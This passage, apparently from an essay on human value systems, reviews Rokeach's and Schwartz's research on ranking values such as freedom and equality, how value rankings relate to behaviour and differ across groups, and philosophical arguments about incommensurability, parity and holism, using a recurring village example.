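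McLellan, who worked with Rokeach, tested which parts of the procedure were necessary. He randomly assigned 300 students to a control group or to one of four versions of the session. The full version gave students their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. The other three each left out one of these. Four weeks later, the versions without other students' rankings or without the interpretation had not significantly changed how students ranked equality or freedom. McLellan saw this as evidence that suggestion alone is not enough to produce even the appearance of changed values.

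Some students in his study may simply have given more acceptable answers, because the two parts he found necessary were the ones in which they learned what their peers thought and what the experimenter thought of those views. Rokeach's long follow-up is evidence against this explanation of the main study, because a wish to please an experimenter would not be enough to make students join an organisation months later.

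It is harder to show that the new ordering caused the new behaviour. The session also told students that neglecting equality might be selfish, which could have made them more willing to join the NAACP whether or not it changed their values. Researchers could check whether the treated students who joined were mainly those who had moved equality up their lists. The treatment raised both freedom and equality, rather than simply moving equality past freedom, so some of the other 16 values on the list must have moved down.

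Other experimenters have changed value rankings in similar ways. Hollen used a persuasive message to raise the importance people gave to "a world of beauty", and the change was slightly larger a month later. According to Maio and colleagues, many experiments have used self-confrontation to change values, attitudes and behaviour.

An experiment with 175 students in Cardiff tested whether changing some values affects others. The students ranked 16 values and then saw an invented average ranking for their university that put one type of value at the top. After reading and writing about why students would care about those values, they ranked 16 different ones. When the invented ranking favoured concern for others, students ranked new values of that type an average of 2.3 places higher than the corresponding values in their first ranking, and self-interested values such as wealth and authority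 2.6 places lower.

When some values rise in a ranking, others have to fall, so the fall alone proves little. But the values that fell most were those opposite the favoured ones on the circle, while those at right angles to the favoured ones hardly moved. This pattern suggests that persuading someone to care more about one value may also change what they are willing to give up for it. The experiment measured only rankings, however, so it doesn't show whether the students would have acted differently.

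### How strong is the link?

Even in the studies that support the theory, values leave most of the variation in people's behaviour unexplained. In the Italian study, universalism accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in votes. The link between benevolence and cooperation is stronger, with a correlation of 0.38, but it comes from only 90 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.54.

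Results are similar for saving energy. The meta-analysis *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* (2021) pooled seven studies with about 5,700 participants. It found an average correlation of 0.27 between pro-environmental values and saving energy or intending to, with individual results ranging from 0.06 to 0.37. If both measures follow a bell-shaped curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that about 59 per cent of people with above-average environmental values save more energy than average, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Carla's concern for nature would therefore be only a rough guide to her electricity use. The meta-analysis measured how much people cared about the environment, but not whether they ranked it above comfort or cost. The trade-off theory implies that this ranking would predict their behaviour better.

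*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (2022) argues that the true link may be even weaker than the published correlations. Many studies ask people to report their own behaviour, often in general terms. Someone who thinks of herself as helpful may say both that helping matters to her and that she often helps, even if she rarely does. Her answers will agree, but mostly because both describe her self-image.

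The game partly addresses this criticism because the researchers recorded actual choices about money. Asking people what they are doing at the time also helps, since it leaves less room for selective memory. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019) uses both kinds of report. Unlike a single observation, repeated reports can show how a person divides their time between conflicting values. But people may still describe their current behaviour in a flattering way.

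Values are so general that we should expect their link to specific behaviour to be somewhat weak. Transport researchers have also found that general attitudes predict specific behaviour poorly. Whether Carla takes the bus on a particular morning depends on the weather, the timetable and how late she is, as well as on how much she cares about nature. Her concern for nature should better predict how she travels over a year, when many of these other influences average out.

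Social norms can also hide the effect of values. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Schwartz found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour that expressed them, but benevolence, security, conformity and achievement only weakly. They suggested that people often do what their group expects, whatever their own priorities. If almost everyone in the village pays their bill on time, researchers can't tell from the payments who cares about fairness and who fears gossip. This may help explain why benevolence predicted behaviour better in the game, where the students didn't know who their partner was and may have felt less pressure to be generous. The explanation is plausible, but unless researchers measure the pressure separately, they could use it to excuse any weak correlation.

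People may also endorse a value sincerely without having thought much about it. The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson argued that values often work as truisms, which people accept as obviously true and rarely question. Landewe, in a student thesis, explains how this could create a gap between values and behaviour, because people who don't know why a value matters connect it less strongly to what they do. In a 2001 experiment by Maio, Olson and colleagues, participants who thought about the reasons for a value behaved more consistently with it afterwards.

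On Jahn and Beck's surface-account, people who praise equality but rarely act on it may not really value it, while on the layer-account they may still value it. On either account, thinking about the reasons for their values could bring people's behaviour closer to what they say they value. It could also change how they order those values, because someone who has never asked why fairness matters has probably never asked why it matters more than self-determination. If Ana has never asked these questions, Ben might change her mind with one good argument at the village meeting.

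## Shared values and differing orderings across people and societies

Ana and Ben share the same values but rank them differently. Rokeach explained conflict between political movements similarly. In his two-value model, the major ideologies of the twentieth century differ mainly in how highly they rank freedom and equality. Democratic socialists rank both high, fascists rank both low, communists rank equality high and freedom low, and free-market capitalists rank freedom high and equality low.

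### Freedom and equality

Rokeach tested the model by counting how often political writers favoured or rejected each of 17 values, then ranking the values by their scores.

| Ideology | Writings | Rank of freedom | Rank of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic socialism | Several socialist authors | 1 | 2 |
| Free-market capitalism | Barry Goldwater, US conservative | 1 | 16 |
| Communism | Lenin | 17 | 1 |
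| Fascism | Hitler | 16 | 17 |

The fit is almost perfect, but Rokeach picked writers who each plainly stood for one ideology, so the counts show that the model can describe clear cases. Ordinary politicians are harder to place. *Voter Preference in a Presidential Election as a Function of Personal Values* (Meltzer, 1971) applied a similar method to the two main candidates in the 1968 US presidential election, adding a point for each sentence that clearly favoured a value and subtracting one for each sentence against it. For the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, equality ranked first among 18 values with a score of 31, and freedom ranked third with 22. In the speeches and writings of the Republican, Richard Nixon, freedom ranked first and equality third. Taken literally, the model would classify both men as socialists, because both values ranked high for each of them. But these counts measure only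 what politicians advocate in public, and candidates have good reason to advocate what most voters already accept.

A later study, *Values in Presidential Inaugural Addresses*, gives the model more support. Raters coded 50 addresses, from Washington's to Reagan's, for eight recurring values, and a factor analysis reduced these to two basic dimensions.

Surveys of voters gave weaker support to the model. In April 1968, Rokeach gave his survey to a national sample of American adults and compared the supporters of seven possible presidential candidates. All seven groups ranked freedom third, so of the model's two values, only equality separated them. Supporters of the three Democrats ranked it among their top six values, supporters of Nixon and Ronald Reagan in the middle six, and supporters of the segregationist George Wallace in the bottom six. This may reflect American politics more than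 a flaw in the model, since the country had few communists or fascists to survey.

Meltzer found the same thing among 83 voters in Lansing, Michigan. Humphrey's voters ranked equality first and Nixon's ranked it fourth, the only clear difference among the 18 values. The two groups' average orderings correlated at 0.84. Only about 30 per cent of the people she contacted returned a usable form, so the sample may not represent the city.

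Her respondents also guessed how each candidate would rank the values. Humphrey's voters expected Nixon to rank equality 17th, and Nixon's own voters expected him to rank it eighth. Neither guess is close to its third-place rank in his texts, though a politician's texts are an uncertain guide to his priorities. People seem to have thought the opposing candidate's values were further from their own than the opposing voters' values were. If so, some apparent conflicts over values in politics come from misjudging the other side.

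In *A Historical Confirmation Of Rokeach’s Findings During The 1960s And 1970s*, Greenwood, Murphy and colleagues (2006) collected 1,476 questionnaires and found that in 2004 Democrats gave more importance to equality and Republicans to freedom. But they had given the questionnaires to their own students, co-workers, friends and business acquaintances, and about a third of the respondents were in the military. *Is There a Culture War?*, a study of American public opinion, supports the broader point that people's preferences about principles such as freedom and equality conflict along social and political lines.

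The psychologist Philip Tetlock drew a further prediction from Rokeach's model. A politician who holds one value much more strongly than another can settle conflicts between them by playing down the lesser one, while a politician who values both about equally has to work out how each policy affects each value. In Tetlock (1984), *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons*, coders scored ten passages from each of 89 confidential interviews with members of parliament for how many considerations the speaker distinguished and how far he or she connected them. Moderate socialists, who according to the model value both freedom and equality, reasoned in the most complex terms. Moderate conservatives came next, and extreme conservatives and extreme socialists came last. Tetlock had predicted this order, but he took each group's priorities from Rokeach's model, so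 the result supports the model only indirectly.

### An ordering that most nations share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities in values across nations, whereas political research looks for differences. They used ratings from Schwartz's survey in 63 nations. Their three sets of data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations or regions within them, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 students in 54. For each set, they averaged the ratings of each of the ten values, giving every nation equal weight.

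| Value | General population | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To check whether the average ordering reflected individual nations, Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ratings with the average of all the other nations in the set. The median correlation was 0.92 for the general population, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The lowest correlation among the 13 general-population samples was Chile's, at 0.80. The choice of questionnaire items made little difference. When they randomly split the items into two halves 20 times, the orderings from the two halves correlated at 0.84 on average.

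All the black African samples were exceptions, as were the student samples from Fiji and the Philippines. In these samples, people on average put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Some of these data were unreliable, because in a few samples the answers didn't distinguish several of the ten values. But the African samples agreed closely with one another, which suggests a second common ordering. Schwartz and Bardi suggest, but did not test, that it comes from growing up in large, hierarchical households with little privacy, where people can't live together smoothly without obedience and restraint.

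Their explanation of the more common ordering is also tentative. Societies need people to cooperate with those close to them, to work and solve problems, and to get some satisfaction for themselves, in that order of urgency. Benevolence serves the first need directly. Self-direction serves the second and third without harming the first, while power endangers cooperation and so comes last. The account is reasonable, but they already knew the ordering when they devised it, and theorists could probably have explained a different one.

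Value rankings can correlate highly across groups even when the groups differ greatly in how they rate particular values. American students ranked power last, like nearly everyone else, yet they gave it more importance than students elsewhere usually do. They also rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the international norm, where one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Teachers in Singapore ranked self-direction fifth, but their rating was 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for teachers. Finding what is unusual about a group therefore requires comparing it with other groups, because its own ranking shows only what matters most to its members.

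### Similar averages, different people

Two groups can have the same average ordering of values even when their members' orderings are completely different. For example, Ana and Ben could have the same average ordering of three values as Gita and Hugo in the next village, even if no two of the four people rank those values the same way.

| Person | Fairness | Self-determination | Care for nature |
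|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **Average of Ana and Ben** | **6** | **5** | **3.5** |
| Gita | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Hugo | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average of Gita and Hugo** | **6** | **5** | **3.5** |

The two villages' averages correlate perfectly. Gita and Hugo both have the average ordering, but Ana and Ben don't, because Ana puts nature second and Ben puts self-determination first. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly expect the same arguments in both villages.

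The correlations between nations therefore can't show how much individuals agree. To measure that, researchers have to compare the variation among people within a country with the variation between countries. In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz used three large datasets, each with its own measure of values: students and teachers from 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, which they took to refute strong claims that culture determines people's priorities. The psychologist Paul Hanel and colleagues studied how people in different countries understand values, and in 2018 they also reported clearly more variation within countries than between them.

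If nationality accounted for a tenth of the variation in how much importance people give to fairness, the typical gap between two people from the same country would be about 95 per cent as large as the gap between two people from different countries. We could infer little about how someone orders their values from where they live.

The raw figures somewhat overstate how much values vary within a country, because they include careless answers and differences in how people use the scale. Still, three different measures led to the same conclusion, and it fits the village example, in which many of the people who order their values differently from Ana live close to her.

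### One word, several meanings

All these studies assume that people who rate "freedom" are rating the same thing. In his half of Williams and Albert, Williams doubts this because he thinks a value's content depends partly on the other values around it. He writes that people in one society may conceive of freedom only within the limits of submission to a hierarchy, while people in another tie it closely to equality. He concludes that the two societies "will not experience the same 'freedom.'" If he is right, reordering a person's values could also change what some of them mean to that person.

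Albert makes a similar point about health, security, wealth and knowledge, which she calls "similar in name only" across cultures. Knowledge, for instance, may mean revealed religious doctrine, traditional formulas or modern science. Values can also be hard to translate. The Navajo word *hozoni* covers what English speakers separate into aesthetic, practical, spiritual, pleasurable and ethical values. Ranking beauty against goodness on an English questionnaire would force a Navajo speaker to separate values that *hozoni* combines.

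People can mean different things by the same value, even in societies that have much in common. Gustavsson's *Freedom in Mass Values* analysed survey answers from ten affluent Western countries and found commitments to two kinds of freedom, negative freedom (the absence of interference) and positive freedom (governing oneself). Commitment to negative freedom was associated with openness to diversity and disrespect for rules. Commitment to positive freedom was associated with more respect for rules, but not with openness to diversity. Two people could therefore both put freedom first and have opposite attitudes toward rules.

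Rokeach's two-value model is open to this criticism. His survey explains equality as "brotherhood, equal opportunity for all". Someone who wants everyone to be free to compete, however unequal the results, could sincerely rank it high, and so could someone who wants to redistribute wealth. American voters in 1968 differed in how they ranked equality, but the rankings alone don't show whether they disagreed about how important it is or about what it means.

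Schwartz and Bardi report some evidence that values have similar meanings across cultures. In separate analyses of 47 cultures, 45 of the survey's values each fell in the expected place on a map of which values go together, which is the evidence that their meanings are nearly equivalent. This shows that people in different cultures relate a value to other values in similar ways, though they may still picture different things when they read its name.

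In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of particular values. The typical examples differed between the countries in several ways, though students within each country also differed a great deal. In a second study, students could generally match examples to the right values, even when only students from another country had thought of them. It seems that people can share an abstract idea of a value even if different examples come to mind first. These findings roughly fit the view that Schwartz's maps and Williams's doubts are both partly right.

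Two groups can rate the same value differently because they think of different examples of it, even if they agree about each example. Suppose that people in a dry inland village think of saving water when they rate care for nature, and people in a fishing village think of protecting seabirds. The inland villagers give it 6 on average, and the fishing villagers give it 4. If everyone in both villages would rate saving water at 6 and protecting seabirds at 4, they agree about both goals, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the averages that the inland villagers put nature higher.

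Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, since both villages might rate care for nature a 5 even though they disagree about both water and birds. To guard against both errors, researchers could ask people for their examples and then have everyone rate the same list of specific goals. Any remaining differences would be better evidence that people order their values differently. This would make the questionnaire longer, though, and a goal specific enough to mean the same thing everywhere may no longer be a value in Schwartz's sense.

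### From people's orderings to a group's

In Williams and Albert, Albert builds her concept of a cultural value system from what people praise, blame, reward and punish, how they spend time and resources, and what they do when values conflict. She expects values to vary with sex, age, personality and social role, and treats that variation as part of the pattern, whereas writers who compare societies often describe a nation's values as if the nation were one person. The system also includes accepted exceptions. For example, in a strictly patriarchal society, a strong-willed woman with a weak husband may run the household without causing a scandal.

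Florence Kluckhohn's research in New Mexico compared five communities, partly by how they ranked the past, the present and the future. Texan and Mormon settlers put the future first, then the present, then the past. The other three communities put the present first, but the Spanish-Americans put the future second, while the Zuni and Navajo put the past second. Kluckhohn assumed that members of each community would differ among themselves, so a community's ranking may not match that of an individual member.

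A village that wanted a ranking of its own might try voting. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla have these orderings:

| Villager | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fairness | Care for nature | Self-determination |
| Ben | Self-determination | Fairness | Care for nature |
| Carla | Care for nature | Self-determination | Fairness |

They vote on two values at a time. Ana and Ben put fairness above care for nature, so fairness wins by two votes to one. Ana and Carla put care for nature above self-determination, so care for nature wins the second vote. Ben and Carla put self-determination above fairness, so self-determination wins the third, even though it lost to care for nature, which lost to fairness. The group's preferences run in a circle, so no value comes first.

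Each villager has a consistent ordering, and everyone has voted honestly. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Of the 216 ways three people can order three values without ties, only 12 produce a cycle. If all three villagers put fairness first, there would be no cycle however they ordered the rest.

Some patterns of disagreement rule out cycles. Suppose values lay along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each person cared less about a value the further it lay from their favourite. With an odd number of voters and no ties, majority votes would then always give a consistent order. But Schwartz's arrangement of values is a circle, which allows cycles. Take three values spaced evenly around it, and three people who each have a different favourite and lean slightly clockwise towards their second choice. Their orderings have exactly the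 same form as Ana's, Ben's and Carla's.

Other rules avoid the cycle but have other drawbacks. If the villagers gave three points to their first value, two to the second and one to the third, all three values would get six points, and the group would have a tie where its members have definite views. Averaging ratings would probably produce an order, but only by treating Ben's 7 as equal in strength to Ana's 7. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. With three or more things to rank, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions:

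- if everyone puts one value above another, so does the group;
- the group's order of two values depends only on how its members order those two;
- no single member's ordering always prevails.

Williams cites Arrow's book when he writes of an "enormous (and perhaps unbridgeable) gap" between the individual and social levels. Arrow's theorem means that anyone who says "this village puts fairness first" should be able to explain how they derived the village's ordering from the villagers' own, but it does not make talk of a group's value system meaningless.

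### How orderings change over the years

An individual's ordering is easier to define, but it can change. Researchers who follow the same people for years usually find that their values stay quite stable. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another.

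As with the students who answered the portraits questionnaire twice, stable positions don't guarantee stable orderings. If everyone in the village came to care more about security after a series of burglaries, security could overtake stimulation or self-direction in many of their orderings. Researchers therefore also need to look at how each person's values change together.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) tracked how people's values changed over time in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*, using four longitudinal studies from different settings. When one value became more important to a person, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to rise slightly, and opposing values tended to fall. Experimenters in Cardiff produced the same pattern in a single session by favouring one type of value, but here it appeared in the course of people's lives. The more life-changing events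 people had been through, the more their values changed overall.

People's values can change when they migrate. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2011), in *Personal Values Before and After Migration*, questioned people of Finnish descent before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. Universalism and security became more important to them, and power and achievement less. Values on opposite sides of the circle usually change in opposite directions, as universalism did with power and achievement. Security is an exception, because it rose while power, which is next to it, fell. The migrants may have been responding to their new society, to the experience of moving, or to both. A study without a comparable group who stayed in Russia can't fully separate these causes.

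Public events can also change how people rank values on average. Greenwood and colleagues report that Rokeach expected only the values tied to the issues of the day to shift in times of crisis or rapid social change. He and Sandra Ball-Rokeach compared national samples of Americans from 1968 to 1981 and found that most values kept much the same average rank, while equality lost more importance than any other. Because they surveyed different people each time, it's unclear how much of the shift came from individuals changing their minds and how much from younger people replacing older ones.

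Small changes in importance affect a ranking most when two values are nearly equal. If Ana rates fairness at 7, care for nature at 5 and self-determination at 4.5, a one-point change could reverse the order of the last two. A study that reported only whether her full ranking had changed would count this as instability, even though fairness would still come first whenever she had to choose.

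## Whether values can be ranked at all

Studies of voters, migrants and nations assume that people's values have an order. Some philosophers doubt this, or doubt that the same order could hold from one decision to the next. Their arguments bear on two claims, that a person's values have an order and that some order is right for everyone. An argument can refute the second without refuting the first.

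### Berlin's pluralism

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the belief that all good things must in the end be compatible. Complete liberty for the powerful leaves the weak without a decent life, and strict justice leaves no room for mercy. He thought that anyone who expects to grade all values on one scale treats moral decisions as something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform".

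He was making several claims, and not all of them threaten the idea of a value system. The claim that values conflict does not, because people would have no need to order their values if they could have everything.

A second claim is that values lack a common measure. The political theorist George Crowder takes this to be the heart of Berlin's pluralism, and argues that goods such as liberty and equality have no final ranking because nobody can translate their value into other terms. But the step from "no translation" to "no ranking" needs more argument, because people can put things first, second and third without a unit to measure how far apart they are. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates the two ideas. She calls two values incommensurable if no single unit measures both, and two things incomparable if they can't be ranked in the respect that matters.

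The lack of a common unit limits what weights can mean. If Ana gives fairness 0.5 and self-determination 0.3, the numbers can show which exchanges she would accept between particular schemes, which is all that swing weighting elicits, but they can't measure how much of some common substance each value contains. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but he hinted that an agreed currency might work well enough for practical purposes.

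Berlin's third claim is that no general rule settles every conflict between two values. Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, a reply to Crowder, give the example of justice and loyalty. Justice should often win, but loyalty sometimes matters more. They reject the inference that reasoning is no help in such cases. Someone who thinks loyalty matters more in a particular case can give reasons, and others can weigh them and disagree. Berlin and Williams also don't see why a rule such as "justice always wins" would be more rational than a judgement about the case, since people who disagree about cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

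This counts against lexical priority, and against applying any ranking without looking at the circumstances. It is compatible with an ordering that describes how Ana usually judges. Berlin accepted priorities of this kind. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he said that societies must establish priorities, though "never final and absolute" ones, and that the first public obligation is to avoid extreme suffering. Crowder thinks this leaves a tension. In Reset DOC's *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, he says that Berlin's liberalism generally ranks liberty and toleration above some other values, while his pluralism seems to forbid any general ranking. The tension eases if a general ranking can have exceptions, but Crowder thinks Berlin never really admitted the problem.

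Berlin also stressed that choosing between ultimate values may involve a loss that nothing compensates for. Such a loss is compatible with a clear ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher James Griffin's example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla, takes two scoops of it, and still misses the chocolate. Likewise, Ana can regret that households lose freedom under option A and still be sure that fairness matters more.

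### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz argued that some options have no ranking at all, even without a unit. His example is a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. One might conclude that they are equally good, but suppose the legal career improves slightly, perhaps through a small rise in pay. If the two had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would now be better than the musical one, just as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales. Yet it doesn't seem to be. In general terms:

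1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. So A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

Chang named this the small-improvement argument. An older version is about preferences. Duncan Luce attributed it in 1958 to Howard Raiffa, who later helped develop the theory behind swing weighting.

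The argument is about options, but it also raises a problem for exact weights. Suppose Ana is sure that fairness matters more to her than self-determination, but can say only that it matters between 1.06 and 1.67 times as much, the ratios in her two earlier sets of weights. Option A beats option B only if the ratio is above 1.2, so neither wins across the whole range. Raising A's fairness score from 9 to 9.2 improves A, but B still wins at the lowest ratios. A would need a score of about 9.7 to win at every ratio in her range. Ana therefore fits every premise of the argument, even though she ranks the two values without hesitation.

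The ranking can have the same problem. If Ana can't say whether fairness or care for nature matters more, and a slightly larger gain for one of them wouldn't help her decide, it would be wrong to record the two as tied.

### Vagueness, parity and gaps

Some philosophers reply that one career is better and the chooser just doesn't know which. Others reply that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter, because the word has no sharp boundary. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague. John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but he relied on a principle to which several philosophers have found counterexamples.

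Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but she denies that they are incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". To support this, she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of one kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

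The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that Chang's series exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. This criticism weakens the argument for parity but doesn't show that parity is impossible.

The remaining option is to accept the argument's conclusion and leave the pair unranked, as in a partial order. Each explanation describes a value system differently.

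| Explanation | How the two careers compare | What a value system would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the chooser can't tell | A complete order, partly hidden from its owner |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which relation holds | An order with blurred places, which people could sharpen in several ways |
| Parity | They are on a par | An order with four possible relations between values instead of three |
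| Incomparability | No relation of this kind holds | A partial order |

A range of weights like Ana's could represent a vague ordering or a partial one. But *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that parity is incompatible with treating values as intervals. If the proof is correct, such a range couldn't represent parity.

None of the four explanations implies that people lack value systems, but the last three undermine the assumption that everyone's values form an ordinary total order. Researchers who assume such an order for convenience shouldn't treat every close result as a tie. Questionnaires are unlikely to show which explanation is right, since people would hesitate if any of the four were true.

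### Choosing without a ranking

Ana may still be able to choose rationally between two options she can't rank. Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. Ana can meet the second standard even when her ordering has gaps. Chang holds a stricter view, that only a positive relation between the options, which may be parity, can justify a choice. On that view, a choice between truly incomparable options would have no justification.

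Sen's standard has the awkward consequence that a series of choices can each seem justified and still leave someone worse off. Suppose a clarinettist who turned down a legal career later switches to a slightly worse one, because it isn't worse than music. She then switches to a musical career slightly worse than her first, because it isn't worse than the legal one. Finally she pays a small sum to return to her original career, which leaves her where she began but with less money.

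Broome thinks people may change their minds this way without being irrational, as long as they disown the earlier choice. Endorsing both decisions at the same time would be puzzling. Other philosophers point out that careers go well only if people stick to them, so the reasons for choosing music are also reasons against constant switching. On either view, gaps in an ordering make a person's history more important. Two villagers with the same incomplete ordering might reasonably act differently today because one of them has already taken a side.

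### Refusing to compare

Sometimes people refuse to compare two things they value. Raz imagines someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that only people who believe the companionship of a marriage can't be compared with money are able to have it. He doesn't say that companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he thinks such a person has only chosen a different kind of life.

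Chang replies that people refuse the exchange in only one direction. Those who wouldn't sell a friendship would gladly give up money to have one. If friendship and money were incomparable, the relation would be the same both ways. This asymmetry suggests that people rank friendship well above money and resent any hint that the two are close in value.

Tetlock and colleagues studied such reactions experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a child's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They called this a taboo trade-off, meaning a choice between money and a value that people regard as sacred. Participants condemned the administrator if he spent the money on other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the child after long deliberation than if he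 did so at once. When he had to choose which of two children to save, which the researchers called a tragic trade-off, participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

These people could rank a child's life above money, and they thought the order so obvious that hesitating over it reflected badly on the administrator, but they resisted treating the two as exchangeable. People may therefore answer quickly when asked to rank their values but protest when asked to weight them. The protest suggests that many people refuse to openly trade a few of their highest values, though they trade lower ones without embarrassment. It doesn't show that the highest values have no rate of exchange, since a hospital with a fixed budget has to refuse some treatments whether or not anyone names a price.

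### When a value's weight depends on the case

Ana puts fairness above self-determination when the village shares out the cost of solar power. But her elderly father wants to stay in his own house, and because Ana lives nearby, she does nearly all the work of looking after him. If he moved to a care home halfway between her and her brother, they could share the visits evenly. Ana considers the current arrangement unfair, but she thinks her father should decide where he lives. Here she puts self-determination first, and most people would say she is right.

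A less important value can decide a choice when more of it is at stake, so this needn't mean that Ana's ordering has reversed. With her original weights of 0.5 and 0.3, gaining 4 points of fairness wouldn't make up for losing 9 points of self-determination. Differences in how much is at stake probably explain many apparent reversals.

Jonathan Dancy's holism is a more serious challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that, on this view, a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. But it may be a reason only if the audience is receptive, a stronger one if the mood is gloomy, and no reason at all if the remark is also offensive.

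Similarly, in the village, freedom for households normally counts in favour of option B. But suppose some households want that freedom in order to keep a family they dislike off the network. Ana may think this freedom has no weight at all, not just less weight than fairness. No fixed weight for self-determination could express her view.

Dancy complained that people who imagine weighing reasons on kitchen scales expect a reason to weigh the same whatever else is on them, as a kilogram of butter does. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, agrees that a reason's weight can change with context but keeps the model of the scales. Tucker gives each reason a default weight, which features of the situation can cancel, raise or lower before the reason goes on the scales. A promise normally counts in favour of keeping it, but a coerced promise may weigh nothing. A benefit to Bert and a benefit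 to Ernie might each weigh 10 alone but only 18 together. A holist can say that each weighs 9 when the other is present.

A value system can have a default ordering with exceptions. Thomas Aquinas described the order of charity in roughly this way in the thirteenth century. He held that people should normally help those closest to them first, but that a stranger in extreme need can come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another is in greater need, he thought no general rule could decide between them and a prudent person had to judge.

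The other reply is to let the ordering vary with context. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of moral principles argue similarly that even if context changes what counts as a reason, it may do so according to rules that someone could write down. Dancy and those who agree with him answer that such rules would be "cosmic accidents" that could not explain why acts are right or wrong. This objection matters less for describing Ana, because a psychologist who wants to predict her choices needs only a pattern that holds for her, whether or not it reflects a deep truth about morality.

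Both replies become empty if the observer can add exceptions at will. Dalia Drai doubts that anyone can assign default weights in a principled way. Tucker proposes to start from judgements about which acts are permissible and work backwards to the weights that would explain them. More than one explanation may fit those judgements, as with weights inferred from people's choices. In Tucker's example, a man can save either his wife or two strangers. If it is permissible to save his wife, their relationship may be an additional reason to save her, which leaves the weight of her welfare unchanged, or it may make her welfare weigh more for him than a stranger's does.

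Chang raises a related doubt about ranking values in the abstract, and concludes that values have a rank only in relation to what matters in a particular choice. An emergency room doctor could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, and human life seems obviously more important than the pleasure of a good meal. But if she goes out to dinner instead, she hasn't misjudged the value of life, because what matters in her choice is a life that contains a balance of values. Schwartz's survey provides some context for ranking by asking about guiding principles in the respondent's life, but the resulting order may be a poor guide to what that person should do in a particular situation.

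### Specifying values instead of ranking them

Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can often settle a conflict between values without deciding which matters more. He says they can make the values more specific, by spelling out what each one requires, of whom and in what circumstances, until they see what to do. A good specification makes a person's commitments fit together better and support one another.

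Ana might start out believing that people should share costs fairly and that households should run their own affairs. On reflection, she decides that fairness requires every household to help pay for the cable that connects the village to the grid, because everyone uses it, but not for the panels that a neighbour chooses. She now understands self-determination as letting households choose what to put on their own roofs, but not whether to pay for the cable. She has resolved the conflict without ranking the two values, and both now support a third scheme that nobody had proposed.

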